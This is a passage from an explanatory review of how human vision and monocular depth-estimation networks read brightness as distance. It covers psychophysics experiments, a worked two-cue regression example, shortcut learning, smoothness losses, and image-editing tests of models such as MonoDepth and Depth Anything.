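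The bright bands looked nearer, whatever their disparity. When the bands had no disparity, those with 20% contrast looked as deep as a dot surface with about 1.7 arcminutes of disparity (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), and those with 80% contrast looked as deep as one with about 2.5 arcminutes. Changing the bands' disparity by 20 arcminutes changed the matched depth by only about 0.7 arcminutes. Chen and Tyler fitted 40 lines relating the bands' disparity to the matched depth, one for each combination of observer, contrast and band width. Seven slopes differed significantly from zero, but none did after correction for multiple tests.

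Chen and Tyler suggest that the disparity was weak because it came only from the smooth bands. A gradual change from light to dark has no sharp features for the two eyes to match. Stereo software has a similar problem with blank walls. When they overlaid the bands with random dots that had the same disparities, the dots could reverse the apparent depth. Hibbard and colleagues also consider this weak disparity the most likely reason their own results differ, since their dots gave each eye hundreds of sharp features.

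Weak disparity alone does not appear to explain the result, because the standard theory of cue combination should then predict it, and that theory fitted Chen and Tyler's data poorly. The theory weights each cue in proportion to its reliability, measured as the inverse of the variance in people's judgements. Using variances estimated from their data, Chen and Tyler found that the theory's squared error was about twice that of a model in which observers ignored disparity completely. They offer other possible reasons for the difference from earlier studies. Those studies used light from one direction, which the brain may process separately, and people may neglect disparity whenever a single image already gives a strong impression of shape.

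Later work strengthens the case against an explanation based purely on reliability. *Weak overcomes strong in sensory integration* (2024) describes three experiments that combined various shading patterns with a surface that had a strong disparity signal. The shading still changed the shape people saw, and the paper reports that neither the shading's measured reliability nor a rule that lets one cue veto another could account for this. The experiments did not directly test the dark-is-deep rule, because observers judged shape under several kinds of shading, but they make it harder to assume that good disparity information always protects people from misleading brightness.

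People also applied the rule to one of Chen and Tyler's patterns where the physics does not support it. The pattern was bright at the centre and faded smoothly to dark on either side, and observers saw a single bulge. Under diffuse light, a real bulge of that shape would be darkest on its slopes, and the flat area around it would be as bright as its top. No other lighting would produce the pattern either. Chen and Tyler conclude that observers used a simple heuristic, which works for a row of ridges, on a shape it does not fit. Using a rule outside the cases where it works is close to what "shortcut" means for a neural network.

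### Separate patches on a flat background

Experiments with simple patches have often found that brighter patches don't consistently look nearer. *Environmental Lighting Conditions, Phenomenal Contrast, and the Conscious Perception* (Dresp-Langley and Reeves, 2024) reviews studies in which the patch with the strongest contrast tended to look nearest, whether it was brighter or darker than its surroundings. A black square could therefore stand out from a grey background as well as a white square could. Other studies did find an effect of brightness, and the result seems to depend on whether the surroundings change how the patch looks or the patch changes how the surroundings look.

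Dresp-Langley and Reeves showed eight observers two groups of grey squares, one brighter than the other, and asked which group looked nearer. Observers chose the brighter squares significantly more often after 25 minutes in the dark. They did not consistently choose the brighter squares in a room lit like daylight, or after a very bright lamp had temporarily disabled the rods (the eye's receptors for dim light).

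This experiment can't separate brightness from contrast. On the lighter background, the bright squares had a contrast of 0.34 and the dark ones −0.15. On the darker background, the values were 0.73 and 0.40. The brighter squares stood out more on both backgrounds, so a viewer who judged by contrast alone would have chosen them as often as one who judged by brightness.

The mixed findings with patches are compatible with the results for scanned objects. Nothing in a uniform grey square suggests that its luminance comes from light falling on a curved surface, so people have good reason to see it as grey material. Smooth patterns are more likely to look like shading. In Tyler's *Shape from Shading*, blurred spokes of light and dark looked like a solid object under diffuse light, and the depth people saw in them followed the perceived brightness.

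### What else people take from shading

Sun and Schofield (2012), in *Two operational modes in the perception of shape from shading*, found that even on a smooth surface, people sometimes treat brightness as a sign of slope, as for a corrugated roof in sunlight, instead of treating darker areas as deeper. Observers could interpret the same gradient either way, apparently depending on the edges of the pattern. When both boundary edges had the same contrast polarity (for example, both changing from dark to light), observers judged slope. When the polarities were opposite, their judgements came closer to dark-is-deep. When both kinds of edges were present, observers preferred slope but could mix the two interpretations.

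Some researchers doubt that brightness at individual points is the right thing to study. A press release from Justus Liebig University Giessen, *“Weird shading” casts a light on natural 3D perception* (2025), describes work with Yale University suggesting that the brain recovers shape from line patterns that shading creates. Aubuchon and Fleming (2026), in *Cooperative integration of shading and texture in 3D shape perception*, argue that shading and texture, which psychologists call depth cues, often do not specify depth, and that different cues relate to different properties of a shape. These ideas could explain many effects of shading without a dark-is-deep rule. They less easily explain the results with scanned objects, where the experimenters kept the shapes and textures fixed and changed luminance by only a few per cent in proportion to distance. That change could still have altered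 the line patterns slightly, which the experimenters did not test.

People are also poor at judging absolute depth in a picture, even when they can see an object's form. In *The effect of reflectance, depth gain, and scene complexity on perceived depth*, Hornsey, van Dam and colleagues (2024) asked participants to match the tilt of a small marker to the surface at many points on pictures of household objects, then reconstructed the perceived shape from these settings. Replacing an object's colours and texture with uniform grey did not noticeably change its perceived shape. Stretching or squashing the object in depth did not change how deep it looked either.

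## How training lets a network read brightness as distance

If brightness improves a network's predictions on the training images even slightly, training tends to give it some weight. A calculation with two cues shows how much a model can gain and lose by relying on brightness.

### Two cues and a least-squares fit

Suppose a model predicts depth from brightness and one geometric cue, such as how small an object looks. Put all three quantities on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training images, depth has a correlation of 0.8 with the geometric cue and −0.3 with brightness, and the two cues have a correlation of −0.2 with each other. (These figures are invented.) The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. The weights with the lowest squared error satisfy

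w_g − 0.2 w_b = 0.8

−0.2 w_g + w_b = −0.3,

which gives w_g = 0.74/0.96 = 0.77 for the geometric cue and w_b = −0.14/0.96 = −0.15 for brightness. The variance of the error is 1 − 0.8 × 0.77 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.34. With the geometric cue alone, the best weight is 0.8 and the error variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

The table gives the error variance of both rules when the link between brightness and the other two quantities disappears or changes sign at test time.

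| | Same as training | Brightness unrelated | Brightness reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric cue only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Both cues | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Using brightness lowers the error by 0.02 on familiar images and raises it by 0.06 on reversed ones, so it would still lower the average error if fewer than about a quarter of the test images were reversed. A held-out test set keeps the original correlation, so the rule that uses brightness would score better on it.

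The weight on brightness depends on what brightness adds to the geometric cue. The geometric cue alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × −0.2 = −0.16 between brightness and depth. If the actual correlation were −0.16, brightness would add nothing and its weight would be zero. If it were −0.10, the weight would be about +0.06, and the model would treat brighter points as slightly farther away even though they were nearer on average. The sign of the correlation in a training set is therefore not enough to predict the rule a network will learn from it.

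### Cues that add nothing

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the case where the second cue adds no information beyond the first. In their model, the answer depends only on a core feature, and a spurious feature is correlated with the answer only because it is correlated with the core feature. Plain least squares then gives the spurious feature no weight, apart from the effect of noise in the data.

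This changes when training penalises large weights, as ridge regression does by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the error. In the two-cue example with a brightness correlation of −0.16, a λ of 0.5 changes the weight on brightness from 0 to −0.04 and the weight on the other cue from 0.80 to 0.53. Squaring penalises one large weight more than the same total spread over two, so some of the weight moves to brightness.

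When data is limited and noisy, a moderate penalty usually improves predictions by reducing overfitting. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty strength λ that gives the lowest error on familiar data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with λ. Tuning a model for accuracy on familiar data can therefore make it rely on a cue it doesn't need.

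Neural networks can behave this way without an explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a simple network with a fixed random first layer and far more parameters than training examples makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression, even when the network is trained with λ = 0. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks with almost no penalty on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and the networks relied on the spurious colours and backgrounds. The theorem does not cover depth networks, which are much deeper and predict a whole depth map.

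In the theory, a model also relies more on a spurious feature when the feature is simple, meaning that it varies in only a few consistent ways across the data. When Bombari and Mondelli processed the photograph backgrounds to remove such regularities, the models relied less on the backgrounds. Brightness is a good candidate for a simple feature, since a network can read it directly from the pixels, whereas perspective requires comparing lines across the image.

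### Errors that grow gradually

*Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines deep spurious regression as the problem of learning a continuous quantity from data in which some attribute is misleadingly correlated with it, and then predicting well for every combination of the two. A classifier that uses a shortcut may choose the wrong category, while a model that predicts a number can be wrong by a little or a lot.

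In one experiment, a network learned to predict the rotation angle of images of the digit 2. Each of three background colours appeared mostly with one range of angles. At test time, the error increased smoothly with the angle's distance from the usual range for its background. In a matching classification task, where colours went with particular digits, the network was either right or wrong, with little in between.

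If depth networks behave similarly, a wall slightly darker than usual for its distance should cause a small error, and a black wall should cause a larger one. The small errors would be hard to notice in an average score.

Xu and colleagues found large differences on real data too. One network estimated air temperature from outdoor webcam images, with the camera's identity as the misleading attribute. Its mean error was 2.27 degrees for combinations of camera and temperature with more than 100 training images, and 5.22 degrees for combinations with none. Part of that gap may come from having fewer examples of unusual temperatures. Their method gives rare combinations more weight in training and shares information between similar temperatures and cameras. It reduced the overall error from 3.68 to 3.54 degrees. Applying it to depth would require grouping pixels by brightness, because the method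 works with separate categories such as cameras or countries.

### Skip connections

Many depth networks contain an encoder, which reduces the image to increasingly coarse maps of features, and a decoder, which expands those maps into a full-size depth map. The coarse maps lose fine detail, so designers add skip connections, which copy the output of early layers directly to later ones. *Semi-Supervised Deep Learning for Monocular Depth Map Prediction* (2017) reports that these connections made the depth maps more detailed and slightly improved every accuracy measure. However, early layers have done little processing, so their output still resembles the photograph.

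Haji-Esmaeili and Montazer (2018), in *Playing for Depth*, blamed these skip connections for errors in networks they trained on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The networks assigned different depths to a shirt and the man wearing it, to a playing card and the hearts printed on it, and to a carpet and the floor. Haji-Esmaeili and Montazer concluded that the networks were estimating depth mainly from raw intensity. Weakening the outermost skip connections, or randomly switching them off during training, did not solve the problem, so they switched to a different design.

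The evidence is a set of example pictures showing surface markings in depth maps. The pictures do not establish that the networks consistently placed darker markings farther away, so the networks may have copied the pattern without following a fixed rule about brightness.

Haji-Esmaeili and Montazer had also sped up the game's sunrise and sunset to record scenes under different lighting. It makes sense that this would not prevent errors with shirts and playing cards, because a red heart stays darker than the white card around it at any time of day. Varying the illumination weakens only the part of the brightness-distance correlation that comes from illumination. Weakening the part that comes from reflectance would require training images with different paint, dye or print on the same shapes.

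A network can probably learn a brightness shortcut without skip connections. Skip connections carry fine detail, but the encoder can pass on a coarse record of light and dark areas without them.

### The smoothness loss

In self-supervised training, the network learns from video without measured depths. The network predicts the depth of one video frame, a second network estimates how the camera moved, and software uses both to rebuild the frame from a neighbouring one. Training is designed to reduce the photometric loss, which is the difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one.

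As in stereo matching, a blank wall leaves the depth undetermined. Researchers therefore add a smoothness loss that penalises changes in depth, with a lower penalty where the image also changes. *Unsupervised Learning of Monocular Depth Estimation and Visual Odometry* (2018) writes it, for each pixel, as

|∂x d| · exp(−|∂x I|) + |∂y d| · exp(−|∂y I|).

Here d is the predicted inverse depth, I is the image intensity, and ∂x and ∂y are the horizontal and vertical changes from one pixel to the next. *Self-supervised Learning for Single View Depth and Surface Normal Estimation* (2019) states the assumption behind this kind of loss, that edges in an image are very good indicators of discontinuities in the scene. The loss is still used, for example in *An active-learning framework for real-time depth perception from monocular vision streams* (2026).

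Suppose intensity runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the inverse depth changes by one unit between two neighbouring pixels. The penalty is 1 if both pixels have the same intensity, and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 if one is black and the other white. If the inverse depth has to change by one unit somewhere along a row of pixels, but the photometric loss does not determine where, the penalty is smallest at the strongest brightness edge, even if that edge is only a painted stripe and the real corner is a few pixels away.

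The smoothness loss is zero when the network predicts a flat wall with a black stripe as flat, so it does not reward a depth change at the painted edge. If other parts of the training lead the network to give the stripe its own depth, the smoothness loss penalizes that error less than it would on a plain wall.

The loss also cannot teach a network that dark means far. Its formula takes the absolute value of the change in intensity, so the penalty is the same whether the darker side is nearer or farther. The loss helps explain why depth edges follow brightness edges, but the network must learn the direction of the depth change from something else, such as correlations in the training scenes.

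### Frames taken farther apart

Monodepth2, a widely used self-supervised model, rebuilds each frame from the ones just before and after it. *BaseBoostDepth* (Saunders, Manso and Vogiatzis, 2024) trains with frames farther apart. If the camera moves four times as far, the same depth error shifts the rebuilt pixels roughly four times as much, which makes small errors easier to detect.

Wider spacing also makes training harder, because more objects move, change brightness or disappear behind others between frames. When Saunders and colleagues trained Monodepth2 using only frames four steps away, its AbsRel error on the KITTI driving scenes rose from 0.106 to 0.146. But its depth edges improved on the Southampton-York natural scenes, where a measure of the distance from true edges to predicted ones fell from 17.2 to 5.3. The full method, which gradually widens the spacing and corrects the camera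 motion estimates, brought the KITTI error back to 0.106 and lowered the edge measure to 3.8.

The sharper edges came with a stronger link between brightness and predicted depth. In one example image, Saunders and colleagues selected high-contrast regions in the nearer half of the scene and plotted brightness against predicted disparity. They judged the brightness cue to be four times as strong in their model as in Monodepth2. Their model gave brighter pixels larger disparities, placing them nearer, as the dark-is-deep rule would. The effect occurred mainly in regions with fine detail and was weak or absent in smooth ones.

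A single image is weak evidence for the figure of four. The correlation could also have risen because the model drew the details in that image more accurately. If the bright details really were nearer than the dark gaps between them, greater accuracy would strengthen the link between brightness and disparity even if the model did not use brightness as a cue. The model's mistakes are better evidence that it does use brightness. In another image, it placed a white background in front of dark tree branches, and Saunders and colleagues report similar problems with road signs and lane markings.

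They do not establish why wider spacing has this effect. It may put more pressure on the network to separate thin objects from their surroundings. The network makes its prediction from a single frame, and at the scale of a twig or a railing, brightness may be the clearest information available. The dark-is-deep rule would often work for the gaps in hedges and trees during training, but it would fail when the gaps show bright sky.

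Saunders and colleagues tried to remove the problem with what they call inverse augmentations, which presumably swap light and dark in some training images, but they found no satisfactory solution. If the augmentations worked this way, the network may have learned to recognise the inverted images and reverse its rule for them, since a street with a black sky is easy to distinguish from an ordinary one.

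### Dark tissue and bright highlights

Brightness is a much more useful cue to distance in endoscopy, because the lamp moves with the camera. *Unleashing the Power of Depth and Pose Estimation Neural Networks* (Wu and Gu, 2023) tested self-supervised models on SCARED, a set of endoscopic videos of pig abdomens. In one of its examples, Monodepth2 and a specialised model called Endo-SfMLearner appeared to treat dark-coloured tissue as distant background.

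To make the models use more of the image, Wu and Gu hid patches of it during training and required the network to predict depth there. With a patch's brightness hidden, the network had to infer its depth from the surroundings. They also added a second network that adjusts the images to suppress unstable details such as spots of glare. Together, the changes lowered Monodepth2's AbsRel from 0.120 to 0.101, and the dark tissue in the example was no longer predicted to be distant.

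Hiding patches on its own lowered the error only to 0.116, so most of the improvement came from something else. Wu and Gu report that hiding highlights works better than hiding random patches, but their table gives identical figures for every hiding strategy, so it cannot support this claim. They do not measure the error on dark tissue separately, and the overall score could have improved for other reasons, such as less interference from glare.

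*DeLightMono* reports that depth errors in endoscopic images are larger in poorly lit regions. A brightness shortcut could cause this, but so could the greater noise and less visible texture in dark regions. A shortcut would make the predicted depths too large, whereas noise could make them too large or too small.

Explanations like these can fail when tested. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, built a program that finds regions with large depth errors and labels each one with a likely cause. For Depth Anything V2 Small on ordinary indoor photographs, the program attributed 744 of 6,325 failures to poor lighting. The researchers brightened a sample of those regions and ran the model again. The error did not fall reliably more than in similar regions that received the same edit but lacked the label (adjusted p = 0.72). They point out that this result does not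 rule out poor lighting as the cause, because the edit may not have removed the problem. They also measured only the size of the errors, so the experiment does not show whether the model predicted the regions to be nearer after brightening.

*EndoGMDE* (2025) reports that some very bright spots receive too large a depth. A likely reason is the way highlights move. When an endoscope slides sideways past a flat, wet surface that faces it, the lamp's reflection slides along the surface at the same speed. The reflection therefore stays in the same place in the picture, as an infinitely distant point would, and the photometric loss favours a very large depth for it. Monodepth2 reduces this problem by ignoring pixels that look the same in successive frames, but a moving highlight on a curved surface can still cause depth errors.

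Ali and colleagues found better evidence that highlights cause errors. They used rendered rooms in which they could remove shiny reflections without changing anything else. Removing the reflections lowered the error more in regions that had contained more reflected light (rank correlation −0.26). The result comes from indoor scenes and does not show whether highlights make surfaces look nearer or farther.

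A network trained on endoscopy may therefore learn two conflicting associations. Because illumination weakens with distance, it may learn that bright tissue is close, but the way reflections move may also teach it that the brightest spots are far away. A single correlation between brightness and predicted depth could average these associations and make both hard to detect.

### One branch for each cue

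Abidin, Dimas and Iakovidis (2026), in *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation*, tried to separate the cues inside a network. They split each photograph into four maps. Two record colour, one from red to green and the other from blue to yellow. The third, the light-dark map, is a smoothed greyscale version of the photograph, and the fourth, the texture map, contains the finest brightness detail. Four branches of identical design each predict a complete map of inverse depth from one of the four maps, and the network adds the predictions using fixed weights.

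Abidin and colleagues also trained a separate model on each map alone and tested it on KITTI.

| Input | AbsRel |
|---|---|
| Light-dark | 0.139 |
| Red-green | 0.134 |
| Blue-yellow | 0.128 |
| Texture | 0.126 |
| All four | 0.121 |

They then removed each branch in turn and measured how much the combined prediction changed. The relative change was 0.38 for texture, 0.35 for blue-yellow, 0.24 for light-dark and 0.23 for red-green. Removing texture had the most effect near object boundaries, and removing light-dark mainly affected broad, smooth areas.

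The light-dark map is a smoothed greyscale photograph, so it still shows a road narrowing toward the horizon, cars shrinking with distance and buildings on either side. A network can learn to judge depth from these geometric cues without assuming that darker things are farther away, as people can with a black-and-white photograph. The map's AbsRel of 0.139 therefore doesn't show that brightness alone is enough for fairly accurate depth. All four maps show the layout of the street, which may be why their scores are so close. It would help to know the score of a model that receives only each pixel's position in the frame, since distance in driving scenes depends heavily on height in the picture.

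The light-dark branch's last place is not evidence against a brightness shortcut either. The dark-is-deep rule works best over small distances, and Saunders and colleagues saw their effect mainly in fine detail. Smoothing removes much of that detail from the light-dark map, but the texture map keeps it by recording small brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. Some of the texture branch's accuracy could therefore come from reading local brightness as depth. Separating the effects of brightness and layout requires images that change only one of them.

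## Tests that edit the image and leave the geometry alone

Editing a photograph can change the brightness of a scene without changing its layout, so the true depth stays the same. If the prediction changes, the edit caused it, but the edit may have changed more than brightness. Darkening a chair also creates a stronger edge around it and may turn its texture black. The edited image may also be unlike anything in the training set, and a network can fail on an unfamiliar image even if it doesn't use brightness to estimate depth.

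Conflict tests can be hard to interpret, as work on object recognition shows. The best-known test in that field uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let standard convolutional networks choose among all the classes they were trained on. On average, the networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. A preference computed from the remaining quarter is weak evidence of how the networks treat ordinary photographs.

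### Edits to the whole image

Converting a photograph to greyscale removes hue and saturation but keeps luminance, so a network that uses darkness as a cue for distance can still do so. An unchanged prediction therefore suggests that the network does not rely on colour, but does not show whether it relies on brightness. If the prediction gets worse, the network may have used colour as a depth cue, or only to separate a brown chair from a green wall of the same luminance.

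Multiplying the luminance of every pixel by the same factor imitates a longer or shorter exposure. A ridge that is twice as bright as the fold beside it is still twice as bright after the edit. A changed prediction therefore shows that the network is sensitive to the overall light level, which would be plausible in a network trained on endoscopy. A network that compares each point's brightness with its surroundings would pass the test but could still treat darker areas as deeper.

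Contrast edits usually follow the formula

new value = α × old value + β,

with results below 0 or above 255 cut off at those limits. Wu, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Machine Perceive Depth for Indoor Single Images with CNN?*, applied it to indoor test photographs with α between 0.2 and 5. Wu and colleagues found little change in accuracy between 0.6 and 1.6 and a large decline at the extremes. If β is zero, an α of 5 turns every pixel above 51 white, so lost detail could explain the decline. With β at zero the formula also brightens or darkens the whole picture, and the study has no separate test of brightness. It did vary saturation, which had only a slight effect.

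Lowering an image's contrast keeps the order of its luminances, so the darkest fold is still the darkest. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) makes the general point for image classifiers that a degraded image can still contain a highly predictive shortcut, so degrading the input does not necessarily break the correlation.

Inverting luminance reverses the correlation between brightness and distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, each luminance L becomes 1 − L, so a correlation of −0.3 becomes +0.3. A network that relies on the dark-is-deep rule should then predict ridges where there are folds. But a photographic negative also has bright shadows and a black sky, so larger errors alone would prove little. It would be much better evidence if the errors went in the predicted direction, with formerly dark hollows appearing closer.

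### Recoloured and flattened streets

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) made four altered versions of the KITTI driving images and ran MonoDepth, an early self-supervised network, on them.

| Images | AbsRel | Pixels with badly wrong disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 | 30.3% |
| Greyscale | 0.130 | 32.0% |
| False colours, original light and dark | 0.128 | 34.9% |
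| One unrealistic flat colour per object class | 0.192 | 46.3% |
| Average real colour of each object class | 0.244 | 50.0% |

The exact colours mattered little. Flat colours did much more damage, and realistic flat colours did more damage than unrealistic ones. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the network needs contrast between neighbouring regions, or light and dark areas within objects. But flat colours remove texture, shading and shadows together, so the test can't separate their effects.

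The false-colour images also varied in luminance, because the recolouring preserved "value", the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers, instead of luminance. White and pure blue can have the same value, but on a standard screen the blue has only about 7% of the white's luminance. The recolouring must therefore have changed the relative luminance of many objects, yet AbsRel rose by only 0.004. This is weak evidence against a strong rule linking an object's overall luminance to its distance, at least in MonoDepth. The network could still use a rule based on the pattern of light and dark within each object, which survived the recolouring.

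### Cars, fridges and a black strip

Pasting an object into a photograph can set two geometric cues against each other. On a flat road, the distance Z of a car follows from its real height H and its height in the image h, or from the height Y of the camera above the road and the row y where the wheels touch the ground:

Z = f × H / h and Z = f × Y / (y − y₀).

Here f is the focal length and y₀ is the row of the horizon. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.6 metres above the road, a car 10 metres away touches the ground 112 pixels below the horizon, and a car 20 metres away touches it 56 pixels below. If the car is 1.5 metres tall, its height in the image shrinks from 105 pixels at 10 metres to about 53 at 20. Pasting the larger car at the higher position creates a cue conflict, in which size indicates 10 metres and position indicates 20.

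Van Dijk and de Croon cropped cars and other objects from KITTI images and pasted them into free lanes, varying size, position or both. They tested four networks with different kinds of training. The networks still roughly estimated the distance when only the position changed, but none of their estimates changed when only the size did. Estimating distance from position requires accounting for the camera's tilt, and MonoDepth only partly corrected for shifts of the horizon, with a slope of 0.60 where full correction would give 1.

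The pasted objects have no true distance, so the test can measure only relative changes. It also doesn't test the effect of luminance, which a further experiment with MonoDepth addresses. The network often missed a fridge or a dog pasted onto the road and predicted plain road surface there. But it still detected a car after van Dijk and de Croon removed its middle and left the outline. They suspected that the network relied on the dark shadow under almost every car in KITTI.

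They tested this by drawing shapes on 60 street backgrounds and varying the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge. When the edge was black and at least 13 pixels thick, the network's distance estimate was on average within 10% of its estimate for a realistic object. A white edge failed, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. When they painted a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, the network detected both, but only the part of the fridge below the gap between its doors.

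Dark and light edges of similar contrast had different effects, making this a rare result in which the direction of the brightness difference mattered. Contrary to the dark-is-deep rule, the dark strip made MonoDepth predict smaller distances in the region above it. The network had learned to treat a dark strip on a road as the foot of an object, and an upright object is nearer than the road it hides. This shortcut relies on luminance but doesn't convert it directly into distance, and a correlation between brightness and predicted depth over the whole image could easily miss it.

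Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, also found that networks are selective about edges. The networks could predict depth from a sparse set of pixels almost as accurately as from the full image. The important edges were those that helped reveal the layout of the scene, not necessarily the strongest ones. These findings should be retested before they are applied to current models, because *DepthCues* (2024) reports that more human-like depth cues emerge in recent, larger vision models.

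### Changing one object at a time

The closest published test of luminance in a modern depth model is in *Feature Contribution in Monocular Depth Estimation* by Lau, Dasmahapatra and Kim (2024). They used a segmentation program to divide each photograph into objects, then gave each object a random hue, saturation or intensity (their name for value). This preserved the pattern within each object but made comparisons between objects meaningless.

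In a fourth version, the researchers destroyed the texture inside each object by phase scrambling. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, and phase scrambling shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, so the bright and dark places move. They ran Depth Anything, a general-purpose model, on all the versions.

| Edit | AbsRel, KITTI | AbsRel, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.053 |
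| Hue | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| Saturation | 0.085 | 0.059 |
| Intensity | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| Texture | 0.147 | 0.110 |

Randomizing intensity raised the error by 67% outdoors and 58% indoors, far more than randomizing hue or saturation did. In the example pictures, the model often assigned very different depths to neighbouring objects with very different intensities, especially in streets without a clear vanishing point. Lau and colleagues conclude that the model links a sudden change in intensity to a sudden change in depth.

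The paper does not report whether the model placed the darkened objects farther away. If it placed them nearer as often as farther, it was treating strong brightness edges as object boundaries without any rule about which side is deeper. The segmentation also makes the results harder to interpret, because when the program splits one stretch of road into two pieces, the random intensities create a sharp border across a flat surface that a reasonable observer might also take for a kerb.

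Texture edits are at least as hard to interpret. Scrambling a road's texture removes the gradual shrinking of its details with distance, which is a legitimate depth cue, and in one example the model then predicted a single depth for the whole road. Adding texture does not reliably reduce error. When Ali and colleagues added it to indoor regions where their program had attributed the error to a lack of texture, the error did not fall more than in matched regions that received the same edit (adjusted p = 0.72).

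### Networks that see only one cue

Researchers can also train a new network on images that contain only one cue, instead of editing the input of a finished network. The 2025 workshop paper did this for indoor scenes. *Depth Insight* (Wu, Heng and colleagues, 2023) had already described the experiment. The two papers have the same four authors and nearly the same abstract, so they are versions of one study, not independent confirmations.

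Wu and colleagues trained the same type of network on six versions of NYUv2.

| Training and test input | AbsRel | Pixels within 25% of true depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.041 | 98.1% |
| Edge maps | 0.056 | 96.5% |
| Shuffled 16-pixel patches | 0.319 | 50.0% |
| Phase-scrambled colour | 0.475 | 43.5% |
| Phase-scrambled saturation | 0.532 | 36.9% |
| Phase-scrambled greyscale | 0.563 | 36.1% |

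(The text of the preprint gives 0.904 for saturation, which disagrees with its own table.)

The edge maps are the most informative test of whether depth estimation needs brightness. An edge map marks where brightness changes sharply, but not which side is darker. A network given only edges therefore cannot apply the dark-is-deep rule, but it came within 0.015 of the network given the full image. Estimating indoor depth on this test set hardly requires knowing what is light and what is dark. A network trained on full images may still rely on brightness, because training can give weight to a cue that adds almost nothing, as the two-cue calculation showed.

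Wu and colleagues' use of a stored random matrix suggests that they shifted the waves of each photograph and its depth map by the same random amounts. If so, a simple relation between brightness and depth could survive the scrambling. For example, if depth were always 5 metres minus 3 times the brightness, that relation would still hold, apart from the constant, and the network could learn it. The same is true of a rule that compares each pixel with a fixed weighted average of its neighbours. The high error of 0.563 on scrambled greyscale images therefore suggests that NYUv2 has no strong rule of this kind. A weak local rule could still exist, since the overall layout of a room dominates AbsRel. The study also gives no score for a model that always returns the same depth map, so it is unclear whether 0.563 reflects any useful information.

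Wu and colleagues also plotted red, green and blue pixel values against depth for 500 random NYUv2 images. They saw similar distributions across depths and concluded that colour values and depth are not significantly related. They did not compute a correlation, and pooling pixels from whole rooms would hide a link that holds only within individual surfaces, as in the example of the crumpled cloths.

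### Painted holes in flat ground

Pictures on flat surfaces can test a depth model without editing software. If a street artist paints a canyon on a pavement, the pavement is still flat, so any relief in the predicted depth map is an error. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and billboards, outlined the painted areas by hand, and cropped each photograph four ways to remove some of the surroundings.

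No laser measurements existed for these places, so Nguyen and colleagues scored the predictions by how much they bend. For three neighbouring values a, b and c, they compute the second difference a − 2b + c, which is zero if the values lie on a straight line. Their deviation score adds up the largest tenth of these differences inside the painted area, for the full image and for the crop, and combines the two sums. They rescale the prediction within the painted area before computing the score, so the score measures how bumpy the relief is but not its height in centimetres.

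The score suits models that output inverse depth. With the camera from the car example, the road 50, 100 and 150 pixels below the horizon is 22.4, 11.2 and 7.5 metres away. The inverse depths are 0.045, 0.089 and 0.134. They rise in equal steps, apart from rounding, so their second difference is zero. The second difference of the depths is 22.4 − 2 × 11.2 + 7.5 = 7.5. The score would therefore penalise a model that outputs depth, even on a flat road, unless the evaluator inverted the output first. It is safest to compare scores between models with the same kind of output.

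Every model Nguyen and colleagues tested produced false relief. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995 and its predecessor 495, possibly because the newer model produces sharper detail, including detail that isn't there. In four scenes, they used an AI image editor to replace the painting with plain ground. The score fell from 861 to 54, and adding noise to the plain versions raised it only to 65, so the paintings caused most of the false relief. Depth Anything models also predicted more relief in the crops than in the full images, apparently because kerbs and horizons help them identify a flat surface.

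These pictures can't show which painted cue misled the models, because street artists combine converging lines, overlapping shapes and painted shadows. The illusions fool people too. A brightness test would need the simplest possible print, such as smooth light and dark bands on a flat sheet. Rotating the sheet or reversing the bands could then show whether the predicted ridges follow the bright parts.

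Nguyen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a small set of trainable weights to Depth Anything V2 and penalising second differences inside painted areas during training. This lowered the deviation score to 59, but a low score was expected because the training penalised almost the same quantity. Better evidence comes from a separate set of illusions with measured depth, where AbsRel within the illusions fell from 0.14 to 0.03. RAFT-Stereo, an ordinary stereo network, reached 0.04 on that set without special training, because a print looks the same to both cameras and can be matched normally.

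One of the comparison methods, retraining the model's encoder directly, lowered the deviation score to 28, the best result of any method. But the retrained model correctly identified the nearer of two points in ordinary photographs only 58.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the main method and 50% for guessing.

### Consistent, conflicting and decorrelated cues

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) used a more careful design to test models that answer questions about images. Each picture contained two objects, and the model had to name the nearer one. The study tested two cues, the objects' size and their vertical position in the picture.

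Zou and Marttinen rendered 500 scenes for each condition. In the consistent condition, the nearer object looked larger and sat lower, as it usually does in photographs. In the size conflict condition, the farther object looked larger and both objects sat at about the same height. In the height conflict condition, the farther object sat lower and both looked about the same size. In the decorrelated condition, the nearer object was equally often larger or smaller, and equally often higher or lower. They measured both cues from the finished pixels and rendered a scene again if the neutral cue differed too much between the objects.

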